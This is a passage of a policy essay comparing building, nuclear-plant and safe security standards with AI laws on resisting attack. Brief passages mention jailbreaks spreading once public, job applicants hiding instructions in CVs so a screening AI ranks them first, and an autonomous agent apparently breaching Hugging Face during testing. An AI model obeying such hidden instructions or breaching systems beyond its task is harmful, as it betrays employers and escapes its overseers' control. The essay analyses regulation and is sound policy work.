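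Earthquakes provide the best evidence that this is a real problem. According to Whittaker and colleagues, the engineers who wrote the traditional American rules assumed that buildings would remain undamaged in minor earthquakes, suffer only repairable damage in moderate ones, protect life in rare ones and avoid collapse in very rare ones. More than 70 years of damage records show that the rules didn't reliably achieve any of these goals. After an earthquake badly damaged several hospitals in 1971, engineers decided that essential buildings should be 50% stronger and assumed that this would keep them running. Essential buildings stopped working again after the earthquakes of 1989 and 1994, though some may have been older than the rule. Earthquakes exposed these failures, but a prescribed defence against a bomb could stand for the whole life of a building without anyone learning whether it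 works.

The last level is the verification method, which can be a physical test, a calculation or a computer model. Designers rely heavily on models because testing every proposed wall with explosives would be too expensive. The committee warned that the models and their data need validation, and that unqualified users may analyse one part of a building in great detail and neglect the rest. When a design fails, the designer changes it and tries again, and may also reconsider the criteria. Changing a criterion can be sensible if it was badly chosen, but it is also an easy way to make a failed design pass.

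Neale reports mixed evidence on how well fire models work. For one set of test fires in a Scottish apartment, simulations made beforehand overestimated the temperatures of hot gas and surfaces by 20% to 800%. Even when the modellers had the measurements, their errors were 10% to 200%. A separate study, of commercial buildings, came within 16% of a fire's peak rate of heat release. So a model can be accurate, but its user may not be able to tell in advance whether it will be.

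### Neale's two buildings

In 2013 Neale tried the method on the federal government's official arson scenario. It was too vague to model, so he surveyed fire investigators about what was plausible. Of the 18 who answered, eight thought the official scenario likely and seven thought it unlikely. He based his model on a different scenario that they rated higher, with some modifications.

He simulated that fire in two imaginary buildings, each with and without sprinklers. The first was a single-storey office building, with the fire in a small room on the outer wall. The second was a courthouse lobby, 48 by 50 feet and two storeys high. He chose these because 80% of the fires recorded in General Services Administration properties were in offices, and courthouses came second with 10.9%. The software, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a space into small cells and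 calculates how heat and smoke move between them.

Neale took three criteria from federal regulations. The building should prevent flashover, the point at which a whole room is burning, which he defined as 600°C just below the ceiling. The fire should release heat at no more than 1 megawatt. Flames should also stay in the room where the fire began, and he counted them as leaving if a sensor outside reached 815°C. He scored the four runs like this:

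| Building | Prevents flashover | Limits fire to 1 megawatt | Confines flames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with sprinklers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Office without sprinklers | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lobby with sprinklers | Pass | Uncertain | Pass |
| Lobby without sprinklers | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In the model, the office without sprinklers reached flashover about 80 seconds after ignition, and the fire peaked at about 6 megawatts. With sprinklers, there was no flashover and the fire peaked at about 2.5 megawatts. The temperature near the lobby ceiling rose to about 500°C without sprinklers but stayed at or below about 160°C with them.

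The scores are harder to accept. The fire exceeded 1 megawatt within 30 seconds in all four runs, including the one in the sprinklered office, which passed for staying below that limit. Neale seems to have compared the total with the heat from the ignition source alone and allowed a difference of 1 megawatt, but the criterion as he states it has no such allowance. The scores for confining flames are also generous. The unsprinklered office passed, even though Neale explains an odd temperature reading outside it by saying that flames came through the doorway. He also notes that the tip of a flame can be as cool as about 320°C, far below his limit of 815°C.

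Neale also wrote that meeting any one of the three criteria counted as success. All four runs met the flame criterion and so succeeded, including one for an office where the air near the ceiling reached about 800°C. None of the criteria measures the temperature where people walk, which was above 100°C after a minute in the lobby without sprinklers.

The regulation is less of a pass-or-fail test than Neale suggests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes the three results as what complete sprinkler protection "can be expected" to achieve in typical offices and homes. It then requires the engineer to find how soon the fire would break each limit and to use the shortest time as the time available for escape. By that method, people had less than 30 seconds to escape in every run, with or without sprinklers, because the fire always passed 1 megawatt within that time. Neale had no representative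 data on who would be there, so he didn't calculate how long they would need, and his results can't show whether they would get out.

In fairness, Neale meant the exercise as a demonstration and didn't claim to validate any design. It does demonstrate something useful, because once he had defined the fire, he could compare a building with sprinklers to one without them, which the official scenario didn't allow. But the same four runs can look like a success, a mixed result or a disaster depending on how someone reads three short criteria. (He also looked at real fires over three years and found that 86.4% of those in federal offices stayed within the room or object where they began. That is reassuring about ordinary fire safety, but only 5.4% of the fires in his federal data were malicious, so it gives little comfort about arson.)

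### Outside the specified scenario

Engineers optimise a design for its specification, so even if the scenario is well defined, the design may not be able to handle a danger that the specification omits. Vincent Brannigan, a lawyer and professor of fire protection engineering, made this point in a 2002 article that Neale quotes. His examples were the *Titanic*, which he said its engineers had designed to hit icebergs head-on and not to scrape along them, and airbags, which were safe for a person of 5 feet 9 inches but could kill someone shorter.

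Torero (2006), in *The Risk Imposed by Fire to Buildings and How to Address It*, reached a similar conclusion, although he considered performance-based design "ideally suited" to deliberate fires because it can predict how a building will behave in any particular one. He said the main limitation of design fires is that an attack outside the chosen range could have unacceptable results. Choosing the worst case doesn't solve this, because engineers have trouble establishing what the worst case is. The structure, the occupants and the property are all at risk, and in most cases no design minimises the harm to all three.

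Torero also made much the same complaint about prescriptive codes, which leave the level of safety undefined for any fire unlike those in the experiments behind them. I think performance-based design is more exposed because of the saving its supporters advertise. A designer who knows exactly what a building must withstand can leave out everything else, some of which may have been useful. Neale cites a 1981 US government report on the bomber that flew into the Empire State Building in 1945. Fourteen people died but the building was essentially undamaged, and the report credited older construction with a margin of safety that newer towers lacked. Shipe and Carter give the example of a hat truss, a stiff frame at the top of a tower, which normally reduces the building's reserve strength because it lets the designer use the rest of the structure more efficiently.

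Adding a safety margin works well against a larger attack of the same kind. Under the scaled-distance formula, doubling the explosive increases the distance at which it produces a given peak pressure by only about 26%. A building that can withstand a certain charge at 80 feet would therefore face the same peak pressure from twice the charge at about 101 feet, although the blast would last longer. If the main worry is that officials have underestimated the size of the bomb, moving the barriers out by 21 feet is a reasonable response.

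A safety margin helps much less when the attack differs in kind from the fire the engineer planned for. Suppose occupants have six minutes before smoke overcomes them and need four to get out, a margin of two minutes. If an arsonist's fire blocks the nearest exit and the longer route takes seven minutes, smoke will overcome them before they get out. The engineer could have allowed eight minutes, but only by first thinking of the blocked exit, which would then belong in the scenario anyway. The federal regulation has the same limit. It accepts an alternative to sprinklers if the alternative's margin, plus a safety factor, is greater than that of a fully sprinklered building, but the engineer still has to calculate both margins for a particular fire.

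Extra margin can also make things worse. A more forceful airbag might protect a heavy driver better but be more dangerous for a short one. A door that holds off intruders for longer may slow down people trying to escape a fire. Extra margin is an improvement only if the designer has correctly guessed which danger people will face.

Requiring more scenarios helps with some of this, because a designer who has to pass all of them can't optimise for just one. New Zealand's 2012 method has ten fire scenarios, and a widely used American safety code has eight. Both include a very fast fire in the main way out, which Neale regards as arguably an arson scenario. Column removal helps in another way. It starts from the damage, so nobody has to guess the cause.

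Neale describes Brannigan as softening his position on the performance approach, though Brannigan did not withdraw his objection. In 2001 he called a draft of the Code Council's performance code legally flawed because its overall aim for fire safety was unclear. In 2002, in the same article as the *Titanic* example, he encouraged the use of the code's idea of "proportionate response", under which a building's design and response are in proportion to the potential fire.

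The idea addresses part of the problem if it means that damage should grow gradually as the event gets worse. Suppose one building is undamaged by any event up to size 10 but collapses at size 11. A second building starts to suffer damage at size 7, loses a corner at 11 and stays up until 20. The first building does better in a test at size 10, but the second is the better choice if attackers may not stop there. The committee's framework similarly requires that damage to the whole structure not be out of proportion to the original local damage. The matrix encourages the same thing by setting limits for four sizes of event.

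Designers can partly build this in through their choice of materials. Shipe and Carter explain that structural steel, once it begins to yield, can stretch 10 to 15 times as far again without any increase in stress, so a steel frame should bend a long way before it breaks. But that expectation also needs testing. After the 1994 earthquake in California, engineers found unexpected brittle fractures in welded steel frames.

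## How attackers respond to a standard, and tests that use live attackers

Engineers can calculate the damage a specified bomb would do to a building, but how much a standard improves safety also depends on how many attackers switch to another target or method and how well that alternative works.

### A building with two ways in

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference this can make. Suppose intruders can enter a building by route A, which works 60% of the time, or route B, which works 40% of the time. In past records, 80% of intruders used A. A new standard cuts the success rate on A to 10% but does not cover B.

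If intruders go on using the routes in the same proportions, their average success rate falls from

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

to

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The success rate of an intruder who always picks the better route has fallen by a third, from 60% to 40%. Officials who trusted the records would announce that they had cut the risk by 71%.

The records would also mislead them about what to do next. If the proportions stay fixed, half of the remaining 0.16 comes from route A, so making A perfect appears to halve the risk again. But it would not reduce the risk from an intruder who picks the better route. The standard has made the 80% figure out of date, along with any threat definition based on it.

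Some intruders won't notice the change or won't know about B. If a share *s* of those who used A switch to B, the average success rate is 0.16 + 0.24*s*, which is 28% if half of them switch.

Route B may also cost more to attempt. Say success is worth 10 units to the intruder and an attempt on A costs 1. Before the standard, A was worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average, and now it is worth nothing. If an attempt on B costs 2, B is worth 4 − 2 = 2 and the intruder switches. If it costs 5, B loses 1 on average, and an intruder who can do the sum stays at home. The standard then works better than the records suggested, even though it did nothing about B. (Cost to the attacker is also a useful measure for AI safeguards.)

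### Metal detectors and embassies

The best-known evidence on switching comes from airports. The United States began screening all airline passengers in January 1973. There were 11 hijackings from 1973 to 1976, and the economist William Landes estimated in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* (1978) that there would have been 41 to 67 more without screening.

Landes counted hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also looked at other types of attack. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type of attack. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type in a quarter from the recent numbers of every type. They added variables that mark when a policy took effect, so they could estimate how a measure against hijacking affected kidnapping, for example. They did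 this for six policies.

Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. When governments fortified their embassies, fewer attackers seized buildings and held hostages in them, but assassinations increased again. However, some types of attack were complements, meaning they tended to rise and fall together, so a measure against one could also reduce another.

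In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders explains the switching by comparing terrorist groups to businesses with limited resources. If one kind of attack becomes more expensive, they move to a similar kind that hasn't. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of later work, describes defensive measures as raising the cost of an attack or lowering its chance of success, the two quantities in the model above.

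The model assumes that every success is equally harmful, so it may overstate the standard's benefit. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports Sandler's conclusion that attackers who bypassed facilities and attacked people instead may have caused fewer incidents but greater harm to people. If a success by route B does twice as much harm as one by route A, the intruder who moves from A to B raises the expected harm from 0.6 to 0.8.

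All this evidence has weaknesses. Enders and Sandler had no comparison group of airports without detectors. The United States and Cuba also reached an agreement on hijackers in February 1973, a few weeks after screening began, which probably caused part of the fall in American hijackings. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism measures, says there are almost no high-quality evaluations. It accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that displacement "may" happen. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that grades crime programmes, rates airport screening "Promising", but only for reducing hijackings.

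There is more data on ordinary crime, and it is somewhat reassuring. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in 26% of their observations and the opposite effect, in which crime also fell nearby, in 27%. Where crime did move to neighbouring areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the area where the measure was used. Terrorists may be more determined than burglars, so these percentages apply only loosely to terrorism. Still, blocking one route clearly can help. A standard's writers need to find out how difficult the next-best route is for an attacker and how much harm it can do. They can't learn either by counting attacks on the route they've blocked.

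### Can analysts put a probability on an attacker's choice?

Officials with a limited security budget often use probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for systems such as reactors. They estimate the chance of each attack, the chance that it succeeds and the harm it would do, and multiply the three. The chance of each attack is hard to estimate because it changes with the defences.

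In 2008, a National Research Council committee reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism and criticised it for assigning probabilities to terrorists' choices. The committee wanted the department to model those choices as the decisions of an intelligent opponent, and advised against relying on the assessment until the department had fixed the faults.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) developed the criticism. Brown and Cox had both sat on that committee, so their paper isn't an independent second opinion. They mainly argue that terrorists look for information and compare their options before deciding. Terrorists may therefore act on different probabilities from the ones defenders estimated, and a plan built on the defenders' estimates doesn't hedge against the difference.

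Barry Ezell, who had defended the method with several colleagues, complained that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations that his group had already identified. He also argued that intelligence analysts can consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack. This would work fairly well in the two-route model. An analyst who expects 90% of intruders to use route B after the change would predict a success rate of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.37, close to the 0.4 of the intruder who always picks the better route. On this view, using probabilities is fine, and the mistake was to hold the 80% fixed.

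Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that such estimates can be "worse than useless" when attackers know things the analysts don't. Suppose a company has two depots, and every night the alarm is broken at one or the other. A burglar succeeds 90% of the time where the alarm is broken and 10% of the time where it works. An analyst who can't find out which alarm is broken gives each depot an even chance of being the target and predicts a success rate of 50%. But a burglar who learns from a friend on the staff which alarm is broken succeeds 90% of the time. The analyst is right that each depot is equally likely to be the target, but misses that the burglar always chooses the one with the broken alarm.

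Planning for the attacker's best choice avoids this error, but it assumes attackers know things they may not. If officials take it literally, they also have to prepare every building in the country for the worst attack it could face. The two methods seem to suit different questions. An intruder can walk round a building and compare its doors in an afternoon, so its designer should assume that the intruder will find the weakest one. Which of several thousand buildings a group will choose depends much more on its grievances and plans. Officials who have to divide a budget among the buildings can get some information about those from intelligence reports.

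### Who may read the threat

Whoever sets a design-basis threat has to decide whether to publish it. If a public rule required guards to defeat, say, six attackers, a group of seven would know that it exceeded the requirement. If officials keep the number secret, outsiders can't judge whether it is a sensible guess or whether the guards could defeat that many.

The Interagency Security Committee publishes its process but restricts both its threat report and its list of countermeasures to official use. People who want access must email their name, agency, position and reason. Most architects and academics therefore can't check either document for mistakes, and Neale's trouble with the arson scenario suggests there probably are some.

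Attackers' ignorance does have value. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recalls that al Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York in 2001 but decided against it, partly because its operatives thought the airspace was protected. They were wrong, and could have learned this from a published list of what nuclear plants were not required to withstand.

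A regulator can also publish the kinds of attack a standard covers and withhold the numbers, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, does. Section 73.1 of the federal rules on nuclear security, *Purpose and scope* (eCFR), sets out one threat for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could be used in a bomb. The sabotage threat includes an assault from outside, an insider, vehicle bombs on land or water, and a cyberattack. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers in restricted documents. Anyone, including an attacker, can still see which kinds of attack the rule leaves out.

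### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC has had threats of this kind in its rules since 1979. It strengthened them by order in April 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and *Design Basis Threat* (2007) made similar requirements a general rule. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a long-standing critic of the agency, reports that the NRC increased the assumed size of the attacking force but never required plants to defend against attack by jets or drones.

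The NRC stages mock battles, called force-on-force exercises, to check whether plants can meet the threat. Since 2005 the law has required it to hold one at each plant at least every three years. The exercises must simulate the design-basis threat as far as practicable, and the NRC must deal with any conflict of interest that could affect the result.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes how inspectors test a plant's defences. They walk round the site, study the guards' positions and play through attacks on a model of the plant. With advice from members of US Special Operations Command, they then write scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they suspect. A mock adversary force tries to reach a "target set", a group of equipment whose loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, and the plant's guards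 try to stop it. Both sides use simulated weapons, while a second guard force protects the plant from real attackers. The test is adaptive because the attackers plan after studying the defence.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises during 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. Bad weather stopped two more exercises, and the government shutdown stopped another. The NRC rated 30 of the 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards save part of the target set but the attackers get to some of it first. In an ineffective one, the plant fails to show that its protective strategy works.

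Earlier results were much worse. According to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and at 27 of those (47%) the guards couldn't prevent a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. All of these plants were licensed and running, so ordinary inspections had evidently missed a great deal. The NRC ended the tests in 1998 after pressure from the industry. It resumed them after staff who objected went to the press, which is a good argument for letting outsiders know the results.

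Lyman accepts that plants have improved significantly since then, but writes that 5 to 10% still fail each year. The NRC counts eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with none in 2020 or 2024. At around 20 inspections a year, that would average about 5%, the bottom of his range. It's hard to know how much of the improvement since 1998 comes from better guards and how much from practice at this kind of test.

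The result for any one plant is much less informative than the total. Guards who would lose to such a team one time in five still have an 80% chance of winning a single exercise and, if the exercises are independent, a 64% chance of winning two. They also know roughly when the attack is coming, if only because the plant has to provide a second guard force that day. The exercises don't test defenses against attacks from the air or by a larger force than the NRC assumes.

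### The changes of 2026

The NRC cut its own exercises from three per inspection to two in 2014. In January 2026 it cut them to one, plus an exercise that the plant's owner runs and the NRC inspects. A month later, the agency's executive director proposed going back to two, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only one line of attack (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*).

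The commissioners refused. Under their 2 April decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the NRC will keep one exercise for now and stop running exercises after the present three-year cycle. The NRC will then watch an exercise that the owner conducts, a change King's paper had not suggested. The table shows how the arrangements change.

| | In 2025 | 2026 to 2028 | After 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
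| Exercises in each three-year cycle | Two run by the NRC | One run by the NRC and one run by the owner | One run by the owner |
| NRC's role | Plans and runs the attack | Runs one exercise and inspects the other | Observes |
| Who writes the scenario for the NRC's exercise | NRC | Owner, if it wishes, with NRC approval | No NRC exercise |
| If the guards lose | NRC issues a finding against the plant | Owner corrects the weaknesses, with no finding for the loss itself | NRC must present its plan by June 2028 |

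King defended the parts he did propose by arguing that simulations and pauses can distort an exercise, so a plant may lose for reasons that wouldn't matter in a real attack. He also said the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and arguments over scenarios. Under his proposal, plants would still have to correct weaknesses, and the NRC would still choose the targets and approve each scenario. The NRC (2026) adds in a fact sheet that the new process makes better use of the plants' own resources. Failing an exercise has also carried little penalty. The NRC classed every failure from 2018 to 2025 as a finding of "very low" security significance.

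But an owner who helps to write the test has an interest in making it easy. Captain David Orrik, who led the tests of the 1990s, dismissed an earlier industry plan for self-run exercises as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the new decision within days in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), and Lyman calls the industry's request for it "legally dubious". The law requires the Commission to conduct evaluations that "include force-on-force exercises", and it seems at least debatable whether watching an exercise run by someone else is enough.

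Two less prominent changes may matter as much. The staff plan to cap how many features of the design-basis threat attackers can use in an exercise, with a scoring method that the industry is developing. They also plan to stop staging certain tactics that are difficult to simulate fairly, and to assess them through other inspections. King warns that the cap "could create a perception" that exercises don't test the full threat. That would be true of any single exercise, and with one every three years, it could take a long time to cover the rest. Outsiders have had little chance to comment on the scoring method. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a closed meeting about it on 22 April with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group.

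The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines. But according to King's paper, the annual report to Congress will need a new format without formal outcomes, so the figures for 2025 may be among the last of their kind. Without such figures, people outside the agency would find it much harder to notice a decline.

In June the NRC also proposed changing the standard itself. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace many prescriptive rules with performance-based ones. For instance, plants must currently have at least ten armed responders, but under the proposal each plant would work out how many it needs. It could also rely entirely on the police or other outside forces if the Commission approved. Instead of meeting a fixed lighting level, plants would have to detect intruders, using any technology that works. The comment period ended on 27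 July.

Some of the reasons for the change are the usual ones for performance standards. The minimum of ten armed responders is arbitrary, and a good camera may work better than a floodlight. A new reactor whose design can't release a dangerous amount of radiation, whatever the attackers do, arguably doesn't need a large guard force. The NRC estimates the savings at between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

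The most disputed change is to the result that plants must achieve. They are currently required to prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of the spent fuel. The proposal would instead require them to prevent a release of radiation above set doses. Lyman objects that attackers could then cause a meltdown as bad as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage. The NRC describes the new goal as broader because it covers every source of radiation and suits reactors without a conventional core. It expects existing plants to comply by preventing core damage, as they do now. Both can be right. A dose limit is closer to what the public cares about, but applying it requires calculating how much radiation would escape, while a standard based on core damage leaves less room for dispute and allows a margin for error.

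The proposal would also replace the requirement of "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance". This may change little, because the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two terms mean much the same thing in practice. The proposal would make a more concrete change by cutting the required tactical drills at each plant from four a year to two, and each guard's full exercises from one a year to one every three years.

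The NRC is therefore loosening the prescriptive rules and the test at the same time. Either change might be reasonable alone. Whether a plant has ten responders or eight matters less if independent attackers regularly test it, and without independent tests an inspector can at least check that it has the required ten. But if a plant chooses its own number of guards, helps to write the attack and eventually runs the exercise itself, most of the evidence that it meets the performance standard would come from the plant.

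### Safes and the clock

Safes are tested in a similar but simpler way. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes under its UL 687 standard by having its technicians try to break into them. The technicians have the manufacturer's drawings, so they can plan their attack around the weakest point. A safe earns its rating if they can't open the door or make a hole of a set size within the time allowed.

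The test counts only "net working time", when a tool is working on the safe. The clock stops when the technicians rest, change tools or discuss what to do next, so a real break-in that needed 15 minutes of net working time would last longer. The letters in the rating show which tools the technicians may use, and the number gives the net working time in minutes.

| Rating | What the technicians may use | Net working time | Parts tested |
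|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Common hand and power tools | 15 minutes | Door and front |
| TL-30 | A wider range of tools | 30 minutes | Door and front |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and cutting torches | 30 minutes | Door and front |
| TRTL-30x6 | Tools and cutting torches | 30 minutes | All six sides |
| TXTL-60x6 | Tools, torches and explosives | 60 minutes | All six sides |

The rating doesn't claim that a safe will keep burglars out. It gives the owner a period of resistance to a skilled attacker with stated tools, and the owner has to make use of that period. Say an alarm goes off when the burglar starts work and the police take 20 minutes to arrive. A TL-30 safe should hold out with ten minutes to spare, while a TL-15 safe holds out only if the burglar wastes five. With no alarm and an empty building over a long weekend, neither is much use. In general, the protection works if

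time to detect + time to respond < time the barrier holds.

The two-route problem also applies to safes. A safe tested only on its door and front may be weaker elsewhere, and placing it in the middle of a room exposes sides that the rating doesn't cover. The "x6" ratings require tests on every side. A rating for the steel doesn't help if the burglar has learned the combination or threatens an employee who knows it. A rating can also become outdated, because the technicians used the tools available at the time of the test.

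Tests with human attackers provide useful evidence about both safes and nuclear plants, for similar reasons. First, the standard limits the attacker, to a set of tools for a safe and to a team of a certain size and kind for a plant. Without such a limit, no design could pass, and nobody could say what a pass meant. Second, physical limits also slow the attacker. Steel takes time to cut, a team can carry only so much, and a burglar who fails makes a lot of noise and can't try again many times the same night. Third, armed responders are on the way. Both tests measure delay, which is useful only if someone arrives to end the attack. The proposal to let nuclear plants rely on the local police therefore depends heavily on how quickly the police can get there.

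These conditions hold much less well for an AI system. An expert might need a week to find a jailbreak, but once it is public, someone with no skill can copy it in a second. A safeguard that held for a week against the expert may therefore not hold at all against the next person. The company can respond by watching for attacks and closing accounts, but it has to do so before the attacker gets a useful answer, because an answer, unlike stolen jewellery, can't be recovered.

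## What AI laws and company policies require

A safe's rating states which tools the attackers may use and how long the safe must hold out. None of the AI laws and company policies described here gives a safeguard a rating like that. Most require a developer to write, publish and follow a plan for its risks. When they do require a result, they usually describe it with a word such as "appropriate" or "sufficient", which someone still has to interpret.

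### An appropriate level of resistance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that sort job applications, to withstand attack. They must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave.

Article 15 sets a performance standard without a number. Suppose job applicants hide instructions in their CVs for the screening program to rank them first. If the trick works one time in ten on one product and one time in a thousand on another, both makers could call their level of protection appropriate. The article lists some kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but doesn't specify what attacker skill or number of attempts to allow for. New Zealand's early fire code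 had the same problem.

European standards bodies are drafting "harmonised standards" to fill in the details. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a maker who follows it is legally presumed to have complied, much as with a deemed-to-satisfy solution. The standards may therefore end up mattering more than the article. The drafters still have time to finish, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

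Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on general-purpose models, for which the Act has separate rules. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and is mainly management-based. A developer must identify its model's risks, decide in advance which are acceptable, choose safeguards and report to the EU's AI Office. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks.

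The chapter also requires each developer to name the kinds of attacker its security measures are meant to stop, including outside criminals and its own staff. This is close to a design-basis threat, except that the company writes it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much the code leaves open. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew mainly on the code and wrote from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, but left some sections as placeholders for a real company to fill in.

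Britain has no comparable law for the most advanced models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks. That seems the right place to start, because a company can't show that a risk is low enough until somebody has set the acceptable level.

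### Plans that companies must follow

California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar requirement. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant roughly 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers dropped the prohibition in amendments they agreed with the governor.

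The deleted sentence was a performance standard, though a very loose one, since lawyers could have argued for years over what "unreasonable" meant. It would still have let a court judge whether the protection was good enough. Under the final version, courts will mostly look at whether the company did what it said it would do.

A law of this kind gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Suppose one developer promises that expert attackers will get dangerous help in fewer than 1% of attempts, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards. If experts succeed 3% of the time against both, the first has broken its promise and the second probably hasn't, although their customers are equally exposed. Publishing the promises helps a little, because critics can object to vague wording, but the law still penalises the company that was specific.

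California may go further. On 18 November the state released recommendations for new legislation that would include safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### What Congress has in front of it

The federal government has no binding safety standard for advanced models. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, complains that the review has no published criteria and that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. She suggests publishing the capabilities that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. Export controls on encryption worked that way for decades,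 with a public limit on key length and secret assessment methods. Under her proposal, a company would know when it faces a review but not what it must achieve to pass.

In September the heads of six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

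The main bipartisan bill on oversight is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It grew out of a June draft that would make developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish a framework covering their risk thresholds, security and deployment decisions. A summary of that draft from Rep. Trahan's office also describes a federal system for licensing independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers. The first term the Act defines is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so its drafters at least recognised that somebody has to decide how much protection is enough.

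Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan now wants to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. She had published a summary but no new text by late November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported.

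U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 is less well known but comes closer to a standard for resisting attack. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy whose methods must "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques". The testers would need expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". Because these requirements are tied to what real attackers can do, the tests should get harder as attackers improve. But the passage sets no pass mark, so officials would learn how often a skilled team got through but have no threshold for judging the result.

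Anthropic has drafted a bill that does set numerical thresholds. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

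These numbers measure the size of the disaster, but Baker Botts' summary gives no figure for how likely it must be. The government might be able to block every advanced model if "risk" means a one-in-a-million chance, but hardly any if it means an even chance. A building standard would specify both the size and the likelihood, or would at least specify the event and require the design to survive it.

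The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before release. The agency would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* also reports that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an overworked agency could let a model through by not finishing its review.

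The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill may not cover it.

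| Instrument | What it mainly fixes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A result, in general terms | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | A management process | In use, voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A management process | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A management process | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
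| US pre-release review | Government access, with no public pass mark | In use, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Published plans and outside checks | Bill, under revision |
| S. 2938 | The strength of the test | Bill |
| American AI Security Act | Government review before release | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A measure: the ability to shut down | Bill |

The four bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both houses, so lawmakers will probably reintroduce many of these ideas in a different form.

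### What the companies promise

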